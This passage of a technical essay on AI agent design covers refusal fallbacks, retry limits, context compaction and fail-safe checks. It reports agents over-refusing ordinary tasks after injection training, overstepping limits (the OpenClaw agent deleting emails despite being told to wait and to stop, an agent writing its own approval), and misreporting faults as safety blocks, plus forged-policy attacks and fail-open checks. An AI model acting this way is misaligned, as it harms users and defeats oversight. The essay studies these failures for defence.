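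Only a classifier refusal triggers the fallback. If the first model is overloaded, the product receives the overload error and must handle it separately. If the substitute model is overloaded, the server doesn't run it and returns the original refusal, so a capacity problem looks like a content problem. The refusal may then include a field with the name of a model to try directly, which helps to tell the two problems apart. Anthropic advises developers to give the substitute enough capacity for the expected number of refusals.

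Anthropic's routing largely addresses the concern that resending a refused request to another model defeats the safeguard. Anthropic decides which substitutes to allow, recommends none for some categories, and applies each substitute's own safeguards to the request. In categories where it measures few false alarms, it also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt attempts to get round its safeguards at scale. The concern is much stronger when a product's own reviewer or policy check denies a request and the product then tries one model after another until one accepts it. Claude Code's rule about company policy checks prevents this.

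Fallbacks have risks as a general design, but when a message in a long session is flagged, the usual alternative is losing part or all of the conversation.

### How a small refusal rate locks long sessions

A classifier with very few false alarms can still lock many sessions. Suppose it wrongly refuses 0.1% of turns, where a turn is one call to the model, and suppose turns are independent. A session of *n* turns avoids every false refusal with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

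1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If a classifier is right about harmless turns 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false refusal is 9.5% over 100 turns, 39% over 500 and 63% over 1,000. If the flagged text stays in the history and the product has no way to remove it or switch models, the first false refusal locks the session. About two in five 500-turn sessions would then end this way.

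If a fallback rescues nine out of ten refused turns and the session then continues normally, the rate of locking falls to 0.01% per turn, and only 4.9% of 500-turn sessions lock. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would have the same effect, but a product team can usually add a fallback much sooner than a supplier can improve a classifier.

These figures are illustrative, and real turns are not independent. Someone writing security software will trigger a cyber classifier more often than someone planning a holiday. For the same average rate, this clustering means fewer sessions include a refusal, but the affected users may get one in nearly every session. As well as the rate per turn, a product team should therefore measure the share of long sessions that end in a refusal, broken down by type of work.

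### When the model's own training causes the failure

A model can also refuse a harmless task or produce an unusable action because of its training. Asking again or changing the conversation may not help.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. They gave the models up to ten steps for each of 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack work. StruQ trains a model to use markers to separate instructions from data. SecAlign trains it on preferred and rejected responses, and Meta SecAlign is Meta's version of that method.

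| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 49.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 99.0% |

The first-step results are the easiest to interpret, because by then the agent has read only its instructions and the task. Models with StruQ mostly produced actions that the software could not parse. Models with SecAlign refused just under half of the tasks. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the SecAlign version of Llama-3 replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for listing them.

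Li and Zhao argue that these early failures grow into timeouts because the agent's software treats a refusal as a recoverable error and retries, and the model keeps refusing until the steps run out. The table only partly supports this. With StruQ, Llama-3 failed the first step on 75 tasks but ran out of steps on only 19, so it must have recovered on at least 56. Mistral with SecAlign started 52 tasks with a valid action but completed only one, so something after the first step must have stopped the rest. One possible cause is the attack-like phrases that Li and Zhao added to about 30% of tool results to test whether the models overreacted.

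The abstract also overstates the damage by comparing a 99% timeout rate for Mistral with a defence to 13% for Llama without one. Mistral timed out on 49.5% of tasks even without a defence. Every task in the results either completed or timed out, so "completed" may mean little more than stopping within ten steps.

Meta SecAlign did almost no damage on these tasks, so this kind of training need not ruin an agent. Li and Zhao compare it with Llama-3 rather than an undefended Llama-3.1, so the size of the small difference is uncertain. We can infer little about current agents from the percentages because the models have only seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The first-step test is still worth copying, since it takes little effort and finds a broken model before anyone adjusts the number of retries.

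### Blocking an action and explaining why

A retry has a better chance if the agent learns what was wrong. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a safeguard built on this principle, using a benchmark of 580 scenarios in six areas of work, such as email and customer service. Before each tool call runs, three checks look for bad arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. If a check fails, the agent receives a specific correction, such as the name of a missing parameter, and can revise its plan and retry up to twice. If the second retry also fails, the software permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the corrections.

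With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, 151 scenarios failed and 429 passed without the safeguard. Adding it turned 30 of the failures into successes and caused two of the passing scenarios to fail. Across six models, the safeguard raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and it outperformed a set of safety instructions in the prompt for every model.

These results can't show how much the feedback contributed, because the comparison has no safeguard that blocks without explaining. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results, so the grades could be biased towards what that model treats as a correct action. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three agent frameworks in the benchmark, although they tested the safeguard on a competitor's framework.

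The benchmark also shows why a product cannot leave retries to the model's judgment. In about 20% to 32% of failures, depending on the model and framework, the agent kept repeating the same unsuitable tool call. A correction gives the agent a reason to do something else, and a cap on retries ends the attempt if the agent keeps repeating the call.

Even with both, four out of five failing scenarios still failed. A design that relies on corrective feedback needs a usable way to hand cases to a person, because many will remain unresolved.

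### Whether a failed attempt spoils the next one

An agent that retries a whole task usually keeps its failed attempt in the context window. This record of the error could help the next attempt, but it could also lead the agent to repeat the mistake. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) presents a simple model of the harmful case, called context contamination.

A task has *T* steps, and all of them must succeed. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀, so the attempt succeeds with probability

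*p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ.

After a failure, the context is contaminated and the risk per step rises to ε₁. Every later attempt succeeds with the lower probability *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. The agent fails overall only if the first attempt fails and so do all the later ones. With *K* attempts in total, the chance of this is (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹, and therefore

P(success within *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹.

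If the agent clears its context before each retry, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₀)ᴷ.

Yang applies this to results from a coding agent called Verdent. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent resolved 76.1% of 500 real software issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6% of the time, which is 17.4 percentage points above the reported score. With *p*₁ = 0.113, the contamination formula gives 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 81.2%, which matches the reported score.

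The arithmetic is right, but the match is not evidence of contamination, because Yang calculated 0.113 from the 81.2% figure and the formula was bound to give that figure back. Any result between 76.1% and 98.6% would have given a value of *p*₁ that fitted just as well.

Differences in difficulty between tasks explain the numbers equally well. Suppose the agent can solve 81.2% of the issues, and each attempt at one of these has a 93.7% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. The rest are too hard for it. The first attempt then solves 0.812 × 0.937 = 76.1% of all issues. Three attempts solve 81.2%, because they solve almost every issue the agent can solve.

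Yang's own comparison data point towards this explanation. Two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, started afresh on every retry, so earlier failures could not contaminate their context. USEagent solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in five, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with an expected 79.0%. These gaps, of 37 and 35 points, are about twice the size of Verdent's. Yang attributes them to some tasks being harder than others and treats this as a separate problem, but differences in task difficulty could also account for all of Verdent's gap.

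It is also unclear whether Verdent's agent kept its failed attempts in context. Verdent describes "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and compares them to developers' trials and rollbacks. Yang takes this to mean that the attempts shared a context.

Contamination may still occur. Yang quotes developers whose agents kept returning to a wrong address they had used earlier, and the Guardian benchmark's repeated tool calls look similar. But Yang assumes that a failure always makes the next attempt worse, and his conclusion that clearing the context always helps follows from that assumption. When the failed attempt contains a useful error message, clearing everything could lower the chance of success. A reasonable compromise is to start the retry from a clean checkpoint and add a short note saying what failed and why. A team can test this on its own tasks by randomly assigning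 retries to keep the full history, only the note, or nothing.

### Loops that nothing stops

Some agent software has no limit on retries. *When Agents Do Not Stop*, which found the endless planning loop in LiteRAG, searched 6,549 open-source agent projects for such defects. Its scanner traced the paths by which a program can return to an earlier model or tool call and checked whether a firm limit covered each one. It flagged 74 cases, of which six were false alarms and 68 were the confirmed loops mentioned earlier.

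Unlimited retries were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. In 16 others, the agent could call tools indefinitely, and in 14, several agents could talk to each other with no limit on turns. The rest involved loops in workflows, messages that restarted the agent, and agents that called or evaluated one another.

The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of those searched. This is a low estimate because the scanner missed seven cases that the researchers found. The estimate covers only Python programs built with any of eight frameworks.

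Most of these developers had a limit available. The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has a maximum number of turns and raises an error when a run exceeds it. LangGraph limits recursion, and LangChain and CrewAI limit iterations. The defects arise when a developer leaves out the limit, disables it, or puts it in the wrong place. For example, a cap of ten turns on an inner agent doesn't help if an outer loop can restart that agent indefinitely.

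A loop that ends only when the model gives a certain kind of reply also has no firm limit. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the loop ends when the model returns a tool call or usable text. If the reply is empty, the program adds a message requesting a real answer and tries again, so the history grows with each pass. Anthropic's sample code for a basic tool loop has the same weakness, because it runs until the model stops calling tools, with no cap. The sample for paused turns on the same page stops after five requests.

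### Setting limits and deciding what happens at them

An agent needs limits on attempts, time and cost, because each one misses failures that another catches.

Each request should have a limit on attempts, and so should the whole run. Anthropic recommends a separate retry budget for each request, since a single turn can produce several refusals when an agent has subagents, and a shared budget could run out before every refused request gets a retry. But a run can contain any number of requests, so these budgets don't limit the total, and the cap for the run should be set outside the outermost loop. The software should also count identical tool calls that fail with the same error, and block further repeats after two or three failures.

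Limiting the number of attempts is a poor way to control how long a request takes. If the pauses between retries start at one second and double each time, ten retries involve 17 minutes of waiting. If every attempt can also take ten minutes to time out, the request can last more than two hours. A deadline for the whole task prevents this, and the system should check before each retry that enough time remains for it to finish.

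A cost limit catches expensive work that never fails, such as two agents exchanging messages all night. It should include spending by subagents and any refusals the provider charges for. *When Agents Do Not Stop* also recommends limiting the size of the message history, because a loop can fill the context window before it reaches any other limit.

When an agent reaches its retry limit, it should enter a state that someone can move it out of. The limit is itself a safeguard, so a careless one can leave the agent stuck, which it was meant to prevent. These rules avoid the most likely mistakes.

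1. Warn before the limit. The product should keep some time and money in reserve for saving the work, since an agent that has spent its whole budget cannot write a summary of what it did.
2. Stop starting new actions, and let an action already in progress finish or roll back if the deadline allows.
3. Report the result as incomplete. Anthropic's sample for paused turns returns the last partial reply when it reaches its cap, and a caller that doesn't check the stop reason could mistake this for a finished answer.
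4. Record which limit ended the run, the last error and what the agent had already tried. The next person or program needs this to tell a task that was nearly done from one that was going in circles.
5. Don't restart automatically with a fresh budget. An outer program that catches the "too many turns" error and runs the agent again has removed the limit.
6. Offer an action that fits the cause. A user whose task was progressing may only need a larger budget. After repeated refusals, the useful choices are another model or an earlier checkpoint, and a larger budget would only pay for more refusals.

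## Keeping restrictions and working state when memory is lost

Several remedies in the previous section shorten or replace an agent's history, which may be the only place where its restrictions and working notes exist. If a product shortens the history carelessly, the agent can carry on with its task but no longer follow its user's instructions, but if the product fails to shorten it, the session can stop accepting messages.

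### How compaction works

Most coding agents compact their history by asking a model to summarise it.

1. After each turn, the product counts the tokens in the history (a token is a word or part of a word) and compares the total with a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window.
2. At the threshold, the product adds a request for a summary to the end of the history and sends everything to a model, usually the one doing the task.
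3. The product starts a new context with its standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
4. When the new context fills up, the model summarises again, working from the earlier summary and whatever has happened since.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens into summaries of roughly 350 to 860 tokens. Summaries this short have to leave out almost everything, and products mostly ask the model to keep what the agent needs to carry on, namely the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. An agent can carry on without a restriction, which it needs "only to continue correctly", as Salle and colleagues put it. Their summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the models still left many out.

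A rule's position in the conversation also affects whether it survives compaction. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a rule in the first message survived 36% of the time, one in the middle 57%, and one in the last message before compaction 80%. Users tend to state restrictions at the start, far from the request for a summary at the end. A restriction that the agent has obeyed may also leave little trace, because obeying it meant not doing something, whereas work towards a goal leaves files, plans and half-finished code that the agent can reread if it loses track of its progress. If a summary omits a rule that exists only in the conversation, later summaries cannot restore it unless somebody restates it.

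### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where she had installed OpenClaw.

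A screenshot of the chat shows part of this. The agent was running bulk deletion commands, one with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but the commands continued. The mention of a keep list suggests the agent still had some of its working state while breaking the restriction.

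How much email the agent deleted is less certain. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

Yue's own diagnosis is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, according to a follow-up post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Her explanation is plausible, and if the small inbox never filled the context window, those weeks of success could not have revealed the problem.

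Yue sent her later instructions while the deletions were under way, so the loss of the first instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored them. OpenClaw may have held her messages back until the agent finished a step, or the model may have read them and continued. The screenshot fits either explanation. Either way, a better stop control would end the process directly instead of sending the model another message, and it would work from the user's phone.

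### What summaries lose

Wang and colleagues built a test suite, ConPact, to measure the loss. They wrote 15 rules and preferences, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them. They added each one to 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research. After compaction, a model judged whether each rule was still there. On average, 17% of the rules survived.

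That average covers a wide range. Keeping only the last five turns saved almost none of the rules, since they were in the first message. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in its best condition and 6.7% in its worst. In two of the settings, the histories were artificial, made by joining separate conversations, and most of the summarising models were small.

Losses were lower in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 Claude Code sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge. This study is probably the better guide to current coding agents. Summaries dropped only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

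Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarisation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, labelling a rule as an important constraint raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% with one summariser. Repeating a rule also helped, though the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions.

Each summary loses less when compaction happens earlier, because the history is shorter. With compaction at 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90% in the tool-use setting. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often, and the losses add up. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that rule violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results don't show which effect is larger over a whole session.

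### What agents do once the rule is gone

To reproduce the OpenClaw incident, Wang and colleagues gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails, too many to read before compaction at 100,000 tokens. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They instructed it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. They ran the agent 20 times up to compaction, then resumed each run five times with a different neutral phrase each time, such as "Continue." None of the phrases authorised a deletion.

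This produced 100 sessions. None contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. When the researchers restated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13. In one failed session, the summary misstated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because they share 20 histories and 20 summaries.

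Chen tested the same effect on more models and rules. In each scenario, the agent is given a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, does a stretch of harmless work, and then receives a request that would break the rule. Nine rules, seven models, seven conditions and three repetitions gave 1,323 episodes. No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never seen the rule broke it 47% of the time.

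In both experiments, whether the rule survived made a large difference.

| Share of runs with a violation | Summary dropped the rule | Summary kept the rule | Product restated the rule after the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 28 of 75 (37%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 13 of 100 (13%) |
| Chen, nine rules | 38% of 315 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 189 |

Chen's first two figures come from five of the seven models and include runs in which an attacker planted text to push the rule out of the summary. A cruder keyword check on all seven gave 43% when the rule was missing and 1% when it was present.

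Chen also edited the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when Chen put them back, which is good evidence that the missing text causes the violations. The model that writes the summary mattered more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1's violation rate was 7% when it acted on its own summaries and 53% when it acted on DeepSeek's. A team choosing a cheaper model to write summaries should therefore check how many of the rules its summaries include.

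Compaction mainly affected rules that models have no other reason to follow. Violations of company policies, such as a permitted server region or a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations rose by 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message (the standing instructions that a product sends with every request), because compaction left that message intact.

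Chen's 30% figure applies to very short summaries. When summaries were limited to 300 words, 88% of rules survived and 7% of runs had a violation. At 15 words, 23% of rules survived and 28% of runs had a violation.

### Why task scores stay high

Salle and colleagues found that a product team's usual benchmarks mostly don't reveal a loss of this size. They ran models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on three long benchmarks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

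Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold on the first two benchmarks. The third was too noisy to show a difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, was more sensitive to the threshold, scoring 0.38 on research papers at the lowest one and about 0.60 at the higher ones.

Later summaries omitted more of the task's rules. The program-building benchmark forbids copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

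The scores hold up partly because these benchmarks suit compaction. The objective never changes, no user interrupts, and the agent's work is saved on disk. The score also depends only on whether the program works, not on how the agent built it.

In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules cannot explain how it started. The evidence that missing rules lead to forbidden actions comes instead from the inbox test and Chen's episodes.

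### When the agent has the rule and breaks it anyway

Chen recorded no violations when a model judged that the rule had survived, but Wang and colleagues still found deletions in 13% of sessions after restating the restriction. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

One is the number of chances to fail. Each of Chen's episodes ends with a single tool call. In the inbox test, the agent works until its context fills up again or it reaches 800 turns, and the restated rule appears only once, at the start. The same reliability could produce both results. Suppose an agent with the rule in view has a 0.3% chance of breaking it at each decision. Then 14% of 50-decision sessions would include a violation, but there would be a 43% chance of no violations in 279 single decisions, the number of runs in Chen's row where the rule was present.

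The rules also differ, because whether an email address is outside the company is a matter of fact, but "Don't act until I tell you to" requires the model to judge whether the user has given permission, while a script keeps sending it prompts to continue. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. A summary that describes the task as deleting emails also conflicts with the reminder. The inbox test used one model, which wasn't among Chen's seven, so the difference in models may be part of the explanation.

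In Wang and colleagues' larger test suite, the model sometimes broke a rule even when it was in plain view. When they placed the rule after the summary, immediately before a multiple-choice question, the model chose the right action 94–98% of the time, depending on the setting. It did far worse with an untouched history. In the tool-use setting, it complied 65% of the time when the rule was 100,000 tokens back, compared with 98% when the rule came just before the question. Restating a rule is therefore worthwhile even without compaction, but a failure rate of a few percent is too high for an action that nobody can undo.

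An enforced rule removes that remaining risk for the actions it covers. The deletion tool in the inbox test ran whenever the model called it. If the tool had first checked for a recorded approval, it would have blocked every unauthorised deletion, whatever the summary contained. The approval has to be stored outside the conversation, where compaction can't erase it and the model can't invent it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds that the record should count how often each approval has been used, since an agent that retries or resumes after a crash could otherwise reuse it.

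Many products leave such rules as text. Shah and Kathrotia cite research that found no matching software control for 84–96% of the security rules in instruction files. Some of these rules may need judgment that software can't supply. But most of Chen's company policies concerned a recipient, a price or a region, which ordinary code can check in the tool call.

### When compaction can't free the session

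Memory management can also block an agent that has lost nothing. Claude Code has had several failures of this kind.

In the first, compaction works but the context immediately fills up again. Suppose the product compacts at 180,000 tokens. The standing instructions and tool descriptions take 40,000, the summary takes 5,000, and the next step requires reading a file of 150,000. The total is 195,000, so reading the file triggers another compaction, after which the agent needs the file again. In general, the agent can make progress only if

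fixed content + summary + next item < compaction threshold.

This is a livelock, and a limit on failed compactions would never stop it because every compaction succeeds. Claude Code instead counts how many times in a row the context refills, then stops and reports that compaction is "thrashing". Anthropic advises users to have the agent read the file in smaller pieces, drop the large output from the summary, or give the file to a subagent with its own context window. If the error returns in a new conversation, the content loaded at startup may be too large, in which case only trimming it will help.

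In the second, the conversation is too long to compact. According to Anthropic's *Error reference* from May 2026, the compaction command could fail when there wasn't enough room left for the summary. The user could step back several messages and try again, or start a new session and keep the old one for later. Starting compaction earlier leaves more room. A conversation made up of one huge message has a related problem, because there is nothing earlier to summarise.

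Until version 2.1.269, compaction also failed whenever Claude Code couldn't summarise a complete exchange, and the same error recurred on every turn. Anthropic reports that Claude Code can now keep the newest prompt word for word and summarise everything before it.

The third is the overlong tool name described earlier, where compaction depended on the same request that the server was rejecting. Anthropic's repair shortens the name on the user's machine before sending anything to the server. A repair can also target the wrong item. Before version 2.1.299, when one image in a long conversation was too large, Claude Code could remove the newest images instead of the oversized one, so the error returned on every turn.

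Compaction by summary needs a working model, a valid login, enough free space and a history that the server accepts. A product should therefore have at least one way to shrink the history without any of these, such as returning to a checkpoint or replacing old tool results with a short placeholder. When Salle and colleagues tested placeholders alongside normal summaries, scores on the research-paper benchmark stayed close to those with summaries alone. Replacing tool results also leaves the user's messages, and any restrictions in them, untouched.

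### Losing the reasons for earlier decisions

An agent can keep its goal and rules but lose the reasoning that connects them to its actions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a case that lasted about two weeks.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. Anthropic's servers also hold a temporary copy of the processed conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to remove old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Without the temporary copy, the request would be expensive, and a shorter history would reduce the cost.

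Claude Code was meant to remove the reasoning once to save money, but a bug made it do so on every later turn of that session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning for the current work disappeared. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Each removal also made the server's stored copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

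The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Two other changes also reduced quality around that time. A lower default effort level, in place from 4 March to 7 April, overlapped with the bug, and an instruction to write less applied from 16 to 20 April, after the fix. The complaints therefore can't measure the bug's effect alone.

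The effect of losing reasoning seems to depend on the model and on how often the reasoning is lost. When Salle and colleagues removed reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's score did not fall. However, Opus 4.6 was one of the two models affected by Anthropic's bug, which removed reasoning far more often.

An agent can preserve its reasons in a short file that lists the plan, the decisions so far with a sentence of explanation for each, and the approaches that failed. Saving everything is less useful. Salle and colleagues also tried writing the full history to disk before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores on any benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

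### Where to keep each kind of information

Pinned text is a third option, between an enforced rule and an ordinary message. The product stores a rule separately and copies it into the context after every compaction. Chen found that this took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main experiment. Agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions.

The system needs a way to choose what to pin. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any lasting rule to a list. This preserved 90–95% of the rules. Taking rules only from the user's messages also keeps instructions in web pages and files off the list.

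| Place | What belongs there | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced rule, which software checks at each tool call | Limits that code can test and whose breach does lasting harm, such as no deletion without a recorded approval | Development work and some wrongly blocked actions. An unattended run stops if nobody can approve. |
| Durable file that loads with every request | Lasting rules that need judgment, such as "ask before changing the public interface" | Space in every request. The model can still disobey, and outdated lines keep influencing it. |
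| Durable file that the agent opens when needed | Plans, decisions with reasons, failed approaches, and a log of completed actions | The agent has to update the file and read it again. The file can differ from the real state of the work. |
| Pinned text | Restrictions for the current task, such as "don't touch the payments module" | The product may miss a rule, and the model can still disobey. A rule outlives its purpose unless somebody removes it. |
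| Conversation only | One-off requests, and tool results that the agent can fetch again | No upkeep, but any of it can disappear at the next compaction. |

Some information belongs in both an enforced rule and a pinned copy. If an agent is banned from deleting emails without approval, the enforced rule blocks unapproved deletions, and the pinned copy lets the agent see why they are blocked, so that it doesn't waste its retries.

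Stale rules deserve as much attention as lost ones, because they can leave an agent stuck. Suppose a user writes "don't delete anything until I say so", and the product pins it. Later the user writes "go ahead". If that reply exists only in the conversation, the next compaction may drop it while the product restores the ban. An interactive agent will ask again, which is a nuisance, but an unattended one may wait for an approval it has already received. The extractor that Wang and colleagues describe could cause this, because it adds new rules and skips duplicates but has no step for removing a rule.

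Longer-term memory has the same problem. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which facts changed over time. Once earlier facts had reversed, a memory that only added entries performed worse than no memory, while one that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

Letting the conversation cancel a pinned rule isn't safe either. Chen inserted a fake policy update, written as if the operator were replacing the pinned rules. Violations rose from 0% to 17%, and were still at 10% after Chen labelled the rules as impossible to override from the conversation. The model can't reliably distinguish a real update from a forged one when both arrive as text. The user or operator should therefore cancel a rule through a separate control, such as a button beside the list of active rules.

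Each pinned rule should record who set it, which task it covers and when it ends. A rule such as "Don't touch the payments module until Friday's release" can then expire on Friday without anyone remembering it. After each compaction, the product can compare the new context with the list of pinned rules, as Shah and Kathrotia propose, and either reject the summary or add any missing rules. Adding them is usually better, because a product that keeps rejecting summaries can't free space in the context window.

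## Choosing what happens when a safeguard gives no verdict

Ordinary code that checks a recipient or a price nearly always returns an answer. A safeguard that uses a model to judge an action does so less reliably, so designers must decide what the product does with the action when there is no verdict.

### Three reasons for a missing approval

An action can lack approval for three different reasons, and products often treat them as one.

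| Event | What happened | What it indicates about the action | Does another attempt help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe verdict | The safeguard judged the action unsafe | The action is far more likely than average to be harmful | Only if the agent changes the action or the user authorises it |
| Failed check | The safeguard timed out, returned unreadable text, or couldn't fit the conversation | Usually nothing | Often, unless the cause is lasting, such as a conversation that is too long |
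| Refused check | A separate filter refused the safeguard's own request to a model | Very little, because the filter reacted to other text in the conversation | No, as long as that text remains |

An unsafe verdict can be much stronger evidence of harm than a timeout. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls. It caught 83% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million actions the classifier would block 830 harmful ones and 3,996 harmless ones, so a blocked action has a 17% chance of being harmful. After a timeout the chance is still 0.1%, provided that timeouts are unrelated to what the agent was attempting. The sample of 52 is small and the rate of one in 1,000 is invented, but the gap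 is wide enough to justify responding differently to an unsafe verdict and a timeout.

A program that doesn't distinguish a failed check from a verdict can turn the failure into an approval. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. In 30 of the systems, some code responded to an invalid reply or a failed call by continuing with a default. One coding agent has an optional check that asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy. If the request failed, or the reply was empty or unreadable, the program recorded an approval. Two later safeguards would have blocked the action if the check had reported an error, but no error reached them. In a research-writing tool, a model judges whether a topic is appropriate, and the program counts a refusal to answer as a yes.

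The opposite mistake is to present a fault as a safety decision. Older versions of Claude Code did this by counting refused checks as genuine blocks. Agents also do it in their own reports. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents whose tools failed silently, for example by returning nothing. The agents blamed a safety restriction in 0.25% of cases with neutral instructions and in 3.95% with instructions that emphasised safety. They reported far more often that there was no data to find (56.6% of cases with neutral instructions). The study used models that were cheap to run repeatedly, so the rates may differ for the strongest current models. Still, the product should itself record why an approval is missing, because the agent's account may be wrong.

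Some products distinguish between these events. The reviewer agent in OpenAI's Codex can return "approve", "deny" or "timeout", according to *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026). Cisco's *Fail modes* describes a tool that guards coding agents and has one setting for when a guardrail fails and another for when the agent can't reach the gateway.

### Comparing four responses

When a check gives no verdict, a product can block the action, allow it, ask a person, or postpone it until the check works again while the agent does something else.

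| Response | If the action was harmful | If the action was harmless | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | No harm | The agent loses the action and perhaps the task | Irreversible actions with nobody available |
| Allow | Full harm | No cost | Actions that are cheap to undo |
| Ask a person | Harm if the person misses the danger | A short delay, or a long one if nobody answers | Rare, serious actions while somebody is present |
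| Postpone | Harm if the restored check misses the danger | A delay | Work that can wait, when the failure is likely to pass |

Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *H* the cost if a harmful action runs, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Allowing is cheaper when

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*B*.

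Suppose the classifier has timed out, *p* is 0.1%, and blocking a harmless action wastes $20 of work. The reversible action overwrites a test database, which a script can restore for $40. The irreversible action deletes customer records that have no backup, and a mistake would cost $100,000. Asking a person costs $2 of their time, and we assume they never reject a harmless action. Postponing costs $5, and the classifier is then available again with the error rates given above.

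| Response | Expected cost, reversible action | Expected cost, irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
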